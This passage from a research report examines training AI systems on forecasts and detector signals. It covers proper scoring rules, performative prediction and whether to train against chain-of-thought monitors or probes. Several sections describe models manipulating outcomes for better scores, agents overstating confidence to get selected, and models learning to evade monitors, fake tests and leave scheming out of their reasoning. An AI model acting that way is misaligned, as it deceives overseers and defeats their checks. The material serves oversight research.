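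Some systems have learned from predicted long-term value with better results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index, a prediction of 18-month revenue, instead of the revenue itself to learn which customers a company should target. Learning from only one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Learning from the index gave results similar to learning from the true 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a real difference. A targeting rule only chooses who receives an offer, so it has little room for influence, far less than an assistant that writes its own messages.

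Meta (2022) describes a change in how Instagram chooses which notifications to send. Instagram had chosen them by the predicted chance of a click, but someone who would have opened the app anyway may be very likely to click a notification that makes no difference to their activity. It switched to predicting how much a notification would change a person's activity, and sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. This corrects one error in the forecast, though engagement may still be a poor measure of what people value.

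### Choosing and checking the forecaster

The developer must first decide who makes the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the system continues the task. Asking whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally is safer but more restrictive. The developer could also hire a research team or open a prediction market, which may reveal good strategies that the overseer would miss. But traders in a market on the loan system's reward might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so raise the forecast for a trick. The developer should therefore ask forecasters about the outcome that matters, not the reward.

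Forecasters also need information that the assistant doesn't control. For the bus depot, they should get the routes and accounts from the council, because an assistant that summarises them can leave out whatever would lower the forecast. The data used in a statistical forecast should also be outside the assistant's control. If the assistant can send notifications, the developer could count only the users who return without one, though the assistant may then find another way to bring people back.

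Whether to fix the forecast in advance is less simple than it was for forecasts of a question's difficulty. A forecast of an action's consequences has to depend on the action. The developer can still ask the experts to rate a list of options, such as converting all, half or none of the fleet, before the assistant writes anything. The report then can't sway them. (If the council sees the ratings, they may affect what it does, which is a separate problem.)

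The assistant will still learn to recommend whichever option has the highest rating, even if that rating is too high by chance. A longer list of options gives the assistant more freedom but also more chances to benefit from rating errors. If three options are equally good and each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest rating will be about 0.08 too high on average. With 20 options, it will be about 0.19 too high.

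Finally, the developer has to compare the forecasts with real outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable. In the notification example, the developer could randomly keep some users on the old version of the assistant. If yearly satisfaction has a standard deviation of 20 points, a 5-point difference between two groups of 128 users equals two standard errors. An experiment with a few hundred users would therefore probably have shown that the forecast was false.

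The sample should include actions with low forecasts as well as high ones. Platforms tend to stop experiments that start badly, so they have less evidence about whether their negative forecasts are right. A developer who follows up only on reports that experts liked will also lack this evidence, and won't find out when the experts rejected good advice.

The waiting time is harder to fix. By the time yearly results arrive, the developer may have trained several newer versions, each with its own way of raising the forecast. It makes sense to start a new comparison with every major version and check it after one, three and twelve months. A three-month check would have caught the reversal at YouTube. But at Facebook, users without quality filters still looked more active after the first month, and the next figures Sigerson and colleagues give are from two years later.

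## Training forecasters whose forecasts change the outcome

A training run needs far more forecasts than the transport experts can make, so the developer could train a second system, a forecaster, to supply them. It would output a probability, and its reward would depend on how close that probability came to the actual outcome, a market price or an expert's forecast. But if people act on a forecast, the forecaster can also raise its reward by changing what happens.

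### Why a proper score rewards honesty

The usual reward comes from the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so developers use the negative of the score as the reward. Suppose the forecaster believes that a depot conversion has a 0.6 chance of staying within budget. If it reports p, its expected loss is

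0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24.

The 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can reduce it. The rest of the expected loss is zero only if the forecaster reports 0.6. Reporting 0.8 would raise the expected loss to 0.28, and reporting 1 would raise it to 0.40. A rule that makes the honest probability the best report is called a proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules don't make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than the squared difference. A forecaster that believed an event had a probability of 0.6 would lose 0.48 on average by reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 by reporting 1, so it would learn to exaggerate.

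The Brier score calculation assumes the chance stays at 0.6 whatever the forecaster reports. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules relies on this assumption, which McCarthy stated in 1956.

### Training on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date when the market was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and rewarded it with the negative Brier score. They later added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The table gives results on 1,265 newer questions.

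| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

Training put the model ahead of o1, which was probably far larger, but closed only about 40% of the gap to the market. Its forecasts still contained some information that the market price lacked. In a simulation, the researchers bet one share on every question, for the event if the forecast was above the price and against it if the forecast was below. They made $52 on an outlay of $433, and almost all of the profit came from questions where the market was close to even.

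A training method can distort a proper score so that it no longer rewards honest forecasts. A common method samples several forecasts for each question and divides the differences between their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose the true chance is 0.9 and the model tries forecasts of 0.9 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores 0.01 better when the event happens and 0.19 worse when it doesn't, so it is worse by 0.01 on average. After the division, the gain of 0.01 counts as much as the loss of 0.19. The forecast of 1 does better 90% of the time, so training favours it. With this method, 39.3% of the forecasts that Turtel and colleagues collected were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, only 7.9% were, although the model then sometimes produced gibberish and needed extra penalties to prevent it.

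Yes-or-no questions also often reward bad reasoning, because a guess has a good chance of being right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Language models wrote about 52,000 of them from 248,000 news articles. The trained 8-billion-parameter model gave an answer and a confidence q. A correct answer scored 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scored −q². If an answer has a chance c of being right, the expected score is highest when q = c, where it equals c².

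This reward barely encourages guesses on hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, while giving up earns zero. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues then added a full point for a correct answer. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly, but the 5% guess now earns 0.0525 on average. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved while the Brier score stayed the same.

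On 302 later questions from news outlets outside the training data, the model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size, though some larger models gave more correct answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has yet tested this forecaster with real money or in tournaments against experts.

In both projects, a fixed procedure chose the news that the model read. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model run its own searches during training, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also learned to search less, going from 3.8 to 2.25 attempts per question.

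Afifi and colleagues report that the trained model beat every other model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is negligible on 265 questions, and always answering 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.250. The questions were difficult, since the researchers excluded any with a market probability near 0% or 100%, but the market itself scored 0.189. The improvement in calibration is better evidence that the training worked. The survey still recommends comparing that improvement with what a separate calibrator achieves with the same data and computing power. Such a calibrator corrects a finished model's probabilities.

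### Keeping the answers out

A model that trains on past events can score well by finding out what happened instead of forecasting it. Limiting a search engine to articles from before a certain date doesn't fully prevent this, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the search rankings. Chandak and colleagues used frozen monthly copies of the news and withheld everything from the month before each question was resolved. Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed pages and lines dated after the cutoff, and had another model check each remaining search result.

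Training questions can contain their own answers. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected did, even though the instructions for writing them prohibited it. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 carefully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

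Selecting only questions that have already resolved can also reveal their answers. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions in June, each asking whether a different council will sign a contract by December. Thirty of the councils will sign, 15 of them by September. If the developer trains a model in September on the questions resolved so far, all 15 answers will be yes, and the model will learn that councils always sign. To avoid this problem in their test, Turtel and colleagues used only questions whose original closing date had passed.

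Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents leaks altogether. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, gave models up to 500 questions a day, stored their forecasts, and calculated the rewards the next evening. Over eight days, the accuracy and calibration of three small models generally improved. But the researchers discarded about 36% of questions because no answer was available by the next evening. If late results tend to be bad ones, as they might be for building projects, discarding them makes a forecaster too optimistic.

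A one-day wait is also much shorter than the years a depot conversion takes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) has an AI judge score the forecaster's work against a rubric, and uses market questions that resolve only after training. The reward is immediate, but the forecaster may learn to exploit the judge.

### Outcomes or market prices

Outcomes are noisy training targets. A forecaster that gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six is right, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 1 scores better. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of this noise with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Some models trained on the correct answers. Others trained on random draws of 0 or 100, with the correct answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples,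 the models trained on correct answers got about 75% of the problems right. Those trained on random draws averaged 65%, slightly below the 67.5% for models rewarded only for the format of their answers.

A market price is much less noisy than a single outcome. If an event has a 0.6 chance, its outcome has a variance of 0.24 around that chance. A price that is typically wrong by 0.1 has a variance of 0.01, so it estimates the chance about as accurately as the average of 24 outcomes from similar events. The price is also available before the event happens.

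Levy trained small models on the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest questions. On a measure of agreement with the market, where higher is better, the smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. This measure doesn't show how well the models predicted events. In a note from October 2026, Levy adds that eight of the 1,024 news summaries contained the price or something close to it, which is too few to explain the lead over Claude. Levy also says that dividing rewards by their spread weakened the experiments that trained on outcomes, so the thesis probably overstates the advantage of prices. Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues got good results from training on outcomes by using many more questions.

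Training on prices also teaches the forecaster the crowd's mistakes. If traders overrate electric-bus projects by 0.10, so will the forecaster, however many prices it is trained on. About 100 resolved projects would be enough to detect a bias of that size at two standard errors. A sensible compromise would be to train on prices first, while outcomes are scarce, and then on outcomes.

Traders may also react to the forecaster. If they copied its published forecasts, every forecast would match the price and get a perfect score. The developer should therefore score each forecast against a price from before the forecast became public.

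The forecaster shouldn't see the market price either. Afifi and colleagues found that models with access to the price moved their forecasts towards the market's and did not reliably beat it. Copying the price is a good strategy for the model, but the developer could have looked it up without training anything. Han and colleagues let their models access betting sites and acknowledge that the effect is unknown, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find prices.

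### When the forecast changes the chance

These experiments used past events, or events that a small research model was unlikely to affect. Suppose instead that the developer publishes the forecaster's probability, p, that the council will complete its depot conversion. Lenders and suppliers read the forecast and are more likely to withdraw when p is low, so the chance of completion is 0.1 + 0.6p.

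| Announced p | Actual chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The only self-consistent report is 0.25, which makes the chance of completion 25%. But the forecaster gets the best score by announcing 0. This lowers the chance from 25% to 10%, so the forecast is still wrong by ten percentage points, but a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a project that could go either way. Announcing 1 would help the council most but gets the worst score.

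Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a fixed point as a self-consistent report and uses it as the standard of honesty. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it assigns some outcome a probability of zero. As with Frankel and Kartik's fixed point, moving the report slightly away from the fixed point adds almost no error. But the move usually makes the event slightly more or less predictable, so moving in one direction or the other improves the score.

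They also show that, for the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the error (the gap between the best-scoring report and the actual chance) is at most half the strength of the forecast's influence. In the depot example the strength is 0.6, so the error can't exceed 0.30, and it is actually 0.10. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

Changing the scoring rule can shrink the error for yes-or-no events. For example, the reward

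e^(20p) × (1 + 20 × (outcome − p))

is also proper when the forecast has no influence. In the depot example, the best report under this rule is 0.325, and the actual chance is then 0.295. But a forecast of 1 that turned out wrong would lose more than 9 billion points, while a forecast of 0 could gain at most 21, so training on this reward would be hopelessly unstable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can make their limit on the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds simple rules that remove the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events, in a model that includes audits.

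Even a self-consistent forecast can do harm. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and its readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper published 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual probability of a run would match the forecast. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, even though it makes a run much less likely.

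The training method determines whether the forecaster learns to give the harmful report. Suppose the developer repeatedly publishes forecasts, observes how often the projects succeed, and retrains the forecaster to predict that rate. Starting from 0, the forecasts rise to 0.10, 0.16 and 0.20, gradually approaching 0.25. This process treats each observed rate as fixed, so it never rewards the forecaster for changing the rate. If the developer instead published different forecasts for similar projects and used reinforcement learning to reinforce those with the best scores, the forecasts would move towards 0. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a forecaster trained only on past events might also start manipulating outcomes once its forecasts can affect them.

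### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward only forecasts that cannot influence the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, a forecaster that answers as if nobody will read its answer. A separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer before any user sees it (*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, 2021). The developer rewards only the erased answers, and the forecaster doesn't know in advance which those will be.

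Suppose a depot conversion has a 0.40 chance of completion if nobody sees a forecast. The forecaster then does best by reporting 0.40. When the developer publishes that number, lenders react and the chance falls to 0.34. The forecaster has no reason to manipulate the lenders, but its readers get the probability that would hold if nobody saw the forecast.

A warning should state the risk if nobody acts. If the council asks whether the depot's wiring will cause a fire, it wants to know that risk so that it can repair the wiring and prevent the fire. A forecaster scored on published answers would have less reason to give a warning that people will heed, because the repair would make its forecast wrong.

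The main drawback is the amount of data required. If the mechanism erases 1% of answers, the developer needs 500,000 questions to get 5,000 rewards. People also have to do without the erased answers, including some that matter. Erasing one answer doesn't remove the forecaster's influence if another copy publishes a similar forecast about the same project. Training on past events gives the developer unread forecasts without erasing any answers, as long as an earlier version of the forecaster didn't influence those events.

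Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information an answer can contain, which leaves less room for persuasive wording. This wouldn't be enough in the depot example, where a single number causes the harm.

### Forecasts for each option

If the forecast affects the event only through the council's decision, the developer can ask for a separate forecast for each option. Suppose a full conversion has a 0.50 chance of success and a partial one has a 0.25 chance. If the forecasts are honest, the council chooses the full conversion, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the full conversion only a 0.20 chance, the council chooses the partial one, and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The forecaster isn't penalized for lying about the full conversion, because nobody finds out how it would have turned out.

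This example adapts one from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which Hudson describes with a different proper score. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee the best choice. The same difficulty affects decision markets, in which traders bet on the result of each option and the decision-maker follows the prices.

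Chen and colleagues showed that randomising the decision can restore the incentive to forecast honestly. The council could take the option with the better forecast 98% of the time and the other option 2% of the time. The developer would then divide each score by the probability of the option the council took. The 2% option is rarely scored, but its score is multiplied by 50, so both options contribute equally to the expected score. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by changing which option the council prefers.

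The average chance of success falls only from 0.50 to 0.495, but one council in 50 has to choose the worse option on purpose. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to this when an option is bad enough, and may not know the exact probability that they will choose each option. A smaller chance of choosing the worse option makes the scores noisier, so training needs more data.

Another approach, from Oesterheld and Conitzer, is to let the forecaster choose the option and reward it in proportion to the benefit. The developer would then need to measure the benefit, which brings back the original problem of measuring true value.

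### Competing forecasters

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each for being more accurate than the others. With two, each forecaster's reward is its rival's Brier loss minus its own. The council uses the higher of the two forecasts for each option and chooses the option that looks best.

Suppose both forecasters know the true chances, and one reports 0.20 for the full conversion while its rival honestly reports 0.50. The council still chooses the full conversion. The dishonest forecaster's expected loss is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25, so it earns −0.09. If both report 0.20, the council chooses the partial conversion and both earn zero, but either could earn 0.09 by switching to 0.50. An event that is easier to predict reduces both losses equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the council towards it.

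Hudson proves that if forecasters are scored zero-sum, so that one's gain is another's loss, the council takes its best option and gets an honest forecast for it in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no forecaster can score better by changing only its own). No other kind of scoring achieves this. In a toy environment, training on the zero-sum reward made forecasts more accurate and removed manipulation that the forecasters had already learned.

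The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances. A forecaster that knows more than its rival about partial conversions expects to win if the council chooses one, so it has a reason to steer the council that way. The forecasters also need to learn separately, since identical copies would always tie and earn zero whatever they reported. The method covers only influence that works through the council's decision, so the original problem remains if lenders also react to the forecasts.

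### Forecasters that gain from being chosen

A forecast can also affect the forecaster's reward without changing the event, by making people more likely to choose that forecaster. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) studies an employer who wants to hire only good forecasters, when every forecaster wants the job. The employer can't judge them by how consistent their forecasts are, because a bad forecaster can easily fake consistency. If hiring can't be random, the employer does best to test a single prediction at a well-chosen time and hire a forecaster who gets it right.

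For example, suppose each piece of evidence points a good forecaster to the right answer 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. The gap between them is widest after three pieces of evidence, when their predictions are right 97% and 65% of the time. With much more evidence, both are nearly always right, so the test no longer separates them.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar incentive among AI agents. Each agent proposes an answer and reports its confidence, and the system uses only the answers with the highest confidence. A Brier score doesn't prevent exaggeration here. If selection is worth 0.04 to an agent whose true confidence is 0.10 below the cutoff, overstating its confidence by slightly more than 0.10 gains it 0.04 and adds only about 0.01 to its expected Brier loss.

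The researchers tested this with six language-model agents on 200 web-search questions. The system selected two agents for each question. The researchers fixed each agent's answer and initial confidence, described a payoff, and asked the agent for its confidence again.

| Payoff described to the agent | Change in average confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
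| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection and a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

These agents responded to a description of the payoffs and were not trained on them. The experiment shows that language models will exaggerate when they have a reason to, but it doesn't show how quickly they would learn to do so in training.

An existing remedy subtracts the benefit of selection from the agent's payoff, leaving only the proper score. Zhou and colleagues' method also subtracts the value an agent displaces when it takes another's place, and adds a credit if its selected answer proves correct. They gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. With the Brier score alone, reports differed from the agents' initial confidence by 0.325 on average. The existing remedy reduced this difference to 0.007, and their method reduced it to 0.014.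 The existing remedy also led to the right selection more often, on 92.5% of questions compared with 85.5%.

The fuller method did better in simulations where a program chose each report using inexact payoff calculations. At one level of error, 11.2% of reports wrongly changed the selection, compared with 18.6% under the other method. Both methods worked perfectly when the program calculated payoffs exactly, which confirms the formulas but is little evidence of how language models behave.

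Both methods require the developer to know how much each agent values selection. When this value was off by 5%, the fuller method still made the right selection 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simple one. Random audits add noise here too. Checking only 10% of answers, with rewards scaled up to compensate, made the rewards 15 to 30 times as variable as checking every answer.

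## Choosing whether to train on a signal, select with it or hold it back

A developer who has an informative signal still has to decide whether to train on it, use it to select finished models or reports, or hold it back. The same faulty signal can do much more damage in one of these roles than in another.

### Selecting models that pass a test

Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that testing finished models for misalignment (pursuing something other than what the developer intends) is much safer than training on the same test. The 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his example. A developer has a list of training ideas, one in ten of which would produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to pass.

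Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains a model with each, and discards any model that fails. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

Now suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test. Training may make only the small change that turns a failing misaligned model into a passing one. Nearly every model then passes, but still only 10% are aligned. MacDermott thinks this is the likely outcome but doesn't claim to have proved it, since nobody can be sure which path training will take. The 50% figure for selection, by contrast, follows from the assumptions.

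Selecting models with one weak test helps little when few of the candidates are aligned. If 1% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several tests can help if their errors are independent. Passing seven such tests would raise the chance from 1% to 56%, but if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time, the developer would need about 118 runs on average to find one model that passes all seven.

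### When training on the test does better

The comparison changes if training on the test also makes aligned models more common. The rule for updating a probability on a test result applies however the developer produced the model:

odds of alignment after passing = base odds × likelihood ratio.

The base odds are the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it isn't, before anyone looks at the test result. The likelihood ratio is the pass rate of aligned models divided by that of misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, the base odds are 1/9 and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test can change both numbers, for example by reducing the ratio from 9 to 2.

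| Approach | Aligned models before the test | Likelihood ratio | Aligned models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Train on the test, large improvement | 40% | 2 | 57% |
| Train on the test, small improvement | 20% | 2 | 33% |

Training does better in the second row and worse in the third. The two approaches do equally well when training raises the share of aligned models to one third. If training made the test useless, with a ratio of 1, the share would have to reach 50% for them to do equally well. The ratio can also fall below 1. For example, if a test penalises models for admitting mistakes, a deceptive model that never admits any could score higher than a mostly honest one that does. The developer would then do better to ignore the result.

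Timing also matters because a model early in training may be too weak to fake a test, so rewarding a pass may change what the model is like. Later, the same reward may only teach a capable model to fake the test. This is a reason to consider training on some signals early and then stopping, though the argument is about what could happen and doesn't rest on measurements. Developers rarely know any of the numbers in the table, and they can estimate the ratio only from models they already know to be good or bad.

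### Few retries and related failures

Selection needs spare runs, and a large run may be too expensive to repeat often. Suppose the developer can afford three runs and will release the last model if none of them passes. With selection alone, all three fail 55% of the time, and the released model has a 23% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the developer also trains on the test, with the small improvement shown in the table, and that 98% of aligned models and 49% of misaligned ones then pass. At least one of the three runs passes 93% of the time, and the released model has a 31% chance of being aligned. Selection alone does better only if the developer can afford at least six runs.

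A developer willing to release nothing can avoid most of this problem, but in 55% of cases selection would leave them without a model after three runs.

The runs may also succeed or fail together. MacDermott's calculation treats the ideas as independent, but the same people usually think of them and try them on similar models with similar data. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will then end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, because if none works, a misaligned model will eventually pass by luck. The first failure should warn the developer, since it reduces the chance that the ideas work from 10% to about 1%.

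The developer should use failures to learn which ideas are bad and drop them, instead of picking again from the same list. If the research assistant fails a test after each of three similar training runs, a fourth is unlikely to be worth the money, even if the assistant then passes.

### Which signals to reserve

Most developers have several signals, and much of the recent dispute is about which to keep out of training. The dispute has centred on two signals that may reveal a model's intentions. One is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The other is the model's internal states, which researchers can read with probes, small classifiers trained to detect properties such as deception.

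The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are better aligned and some that are only harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that developers train on a model's output but never on the techniques for studying how it produced that output. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects even to training on judgements of output, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

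*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* contrasts these views with those of Neel Nanda, who studies models' internal states. Nanda points out that all training relies on some stand-in for the desired behaviour, and sees no basic reason to allow judgements of behaviour but not of internal states. Internal states might show whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it detected that it was being observed, a difference that is hard to reward by judging the output alone.

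Bronson Schoen replies that having a detector in reserve is the important thing. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the internal states, but one who trains directly on internal states may have nothing further to check. Schoen also worries about the burden of proof, because he expects laboratories to use any technique that helps until someone shows that it hides misbehaviour.

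Nanda answers that internal states can supply many signals, and that if one kind of probe stops working, another may still work. He suggests that a developer could train against a fixed probe, then build a new one to check the result. He is more worried about retraining the probe every 100 steps. He expects this to be the more effective training method, but it might leave a model that no probe can read.

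The disagreement between them depends largely on how much two detectors' mistakes overlap. Suppose each detector misses 10% of bad behaviour. After the developer trains against the first, most of the bad behaviour that remains will be of the kind it misses. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, the second will catch 90% of what remains. If the second also misses half of what the first misses, it will catch only 50%, even though it missed just 10% of bad behaviour before training. A developer should therefore choose which detector to hold back by testing candidates on the cases that the training signal gets wrong.

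Steven Byrnes doubts that a fixed judge can keep a system well behaved as it continues to learn. If training on the judge is strong, he expects the system to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If the training is weak, the system may gradually drift too far for small corrections to bring it back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* replies that drift and correction could form a stable cycle, especially with several different judges. Neither side has tested its claim on a system that learns for years.

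Byrnes also describes a possibly safer way to use such signals. In his account of the human brain, errors in predicting sensory input change beliefs, while rewards change only desires, so wanting something to be true doesn't directly make a person believe it. A developer could try to imitate this by preventing the reward from changing the parts of a model that represent facts, but separating those parts from the rest of a neural network looks very hard.

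### Evidence on training against detectors

The experiments so far don't support a blanket rule on whether to train on a signal. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector could make models more honest if the detector was accurate enough, but could otherwise make them deceptive in ways it missed. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to put hidden faults in code, using one monitor that read its output and another that also read its reasoning. The model learned to get past either monitor when it was the only one used in training. When both were used, the model could no longer use its reasoning to do better without alerting the second monitor.

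Kaufmann and colleagues predict when rewarding the chain of thought will make it less informative by dividing the reward into a part for the output and a part for the reasoning, then asking whether the two are aligned, unrelated or in conflict. For the research assistant, a small reward for clear reasoning probably has little to do with the accuracy check. A penalty for reasoning about how to impress the panel conflicts with a reward for impressing it, so the assistant can earn more reward by still trying to impress the panel but leaving this out of its reasoning. In their experiments, only conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to monitors.

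A developer can also respond to a detector without subtracting points from the reward. If the research assistant exploits a fault in the accuracy check, the developer can repair the check or leave the affected reports out of training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third response. When a monitor detects cheating, the method confines what the model learns from that cheating to a set of parameters that the developer later removes. This prevented cheating in the paper's experiments, including some that the monitors could not detect, but the experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

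*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes, as a best guess, that developers should probably train on some of these signals, maybe many, and keep others for evaluation. Training on a signal seems reasonable when there is a good substitute in reserve. The case for training on the chain of thought is much weaker, because people can read it directly and it has few equally convenient substitutes.

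### How repeated selection wears out a test

In MacDermott's analysis, a developer draws models at random and stops at the first one that passes. Real developers look at the scores, change whatever seems to be lowering them, and test again, and each round makes the next score slightly less trustworthy.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, as with the experts' ratings of a list of options. If the two-day assessment team scores 300 reports from each of 20 equally good versions of the research assistant, with a standard error of about 0.012 for each average, the top version will look about 0.02 better than it is. Scoring new reports would correct this small error. The error can grow much larger if the developer keeps reusing the same 300 questions and designs each version to fix what went wrong on them last time.

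*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the danger of reusing held-out data. The data had random labels, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst repeatedly consulted a held-out set to decide which variables to keep, and ended up with a classifier that appeared about 63% accurate on that set.

Their remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The program calculates each answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and it allows only a limited number of such answers. The analyst can then ask far more questions before the held-out set becomes unreliable.

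In a simpler version that would suit the research assistant, someone outside the training team could keep the questions and reveal only whether each version of the assistant passes. Ten pass-or-fail answers can lead the developer to at most 1,024 different final versions. Even if the developer ended up with the luckiest of these, its score would on average be too high by at most 3.7 standard errors, or about 0.04. Training on the signal offers no such protection, because a run may use it more than a million times. But the 0.04 limit covers only luck, and a weakness of the assessors, such as a taste for polished prose, could still inflate the score.

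The history of image recognition suggests that a test becomes less reliable quite slowly under ordinary selection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for years. Models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new version of one collection, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the other. Yet they ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old tests came with larger gains on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and that repeated use of the old tests was not the main cause of the drop.

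Unlike an image classifier, a language model may recognise that it is taking a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A test can therefore become less useful even if nobody trains on it or selects with it. OpenAI also found that models that often tried to work out what an evaluator wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what one might expect. But models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use. As with the image collections, the scores were more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a model would misbehave.

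### What laboratories keep out of the reward

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a leading model continues. Its guidelines use different signals in different ways. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, graders should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, which makes that signal part of the reward. Developers should track whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress, which is a form of selection. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it.

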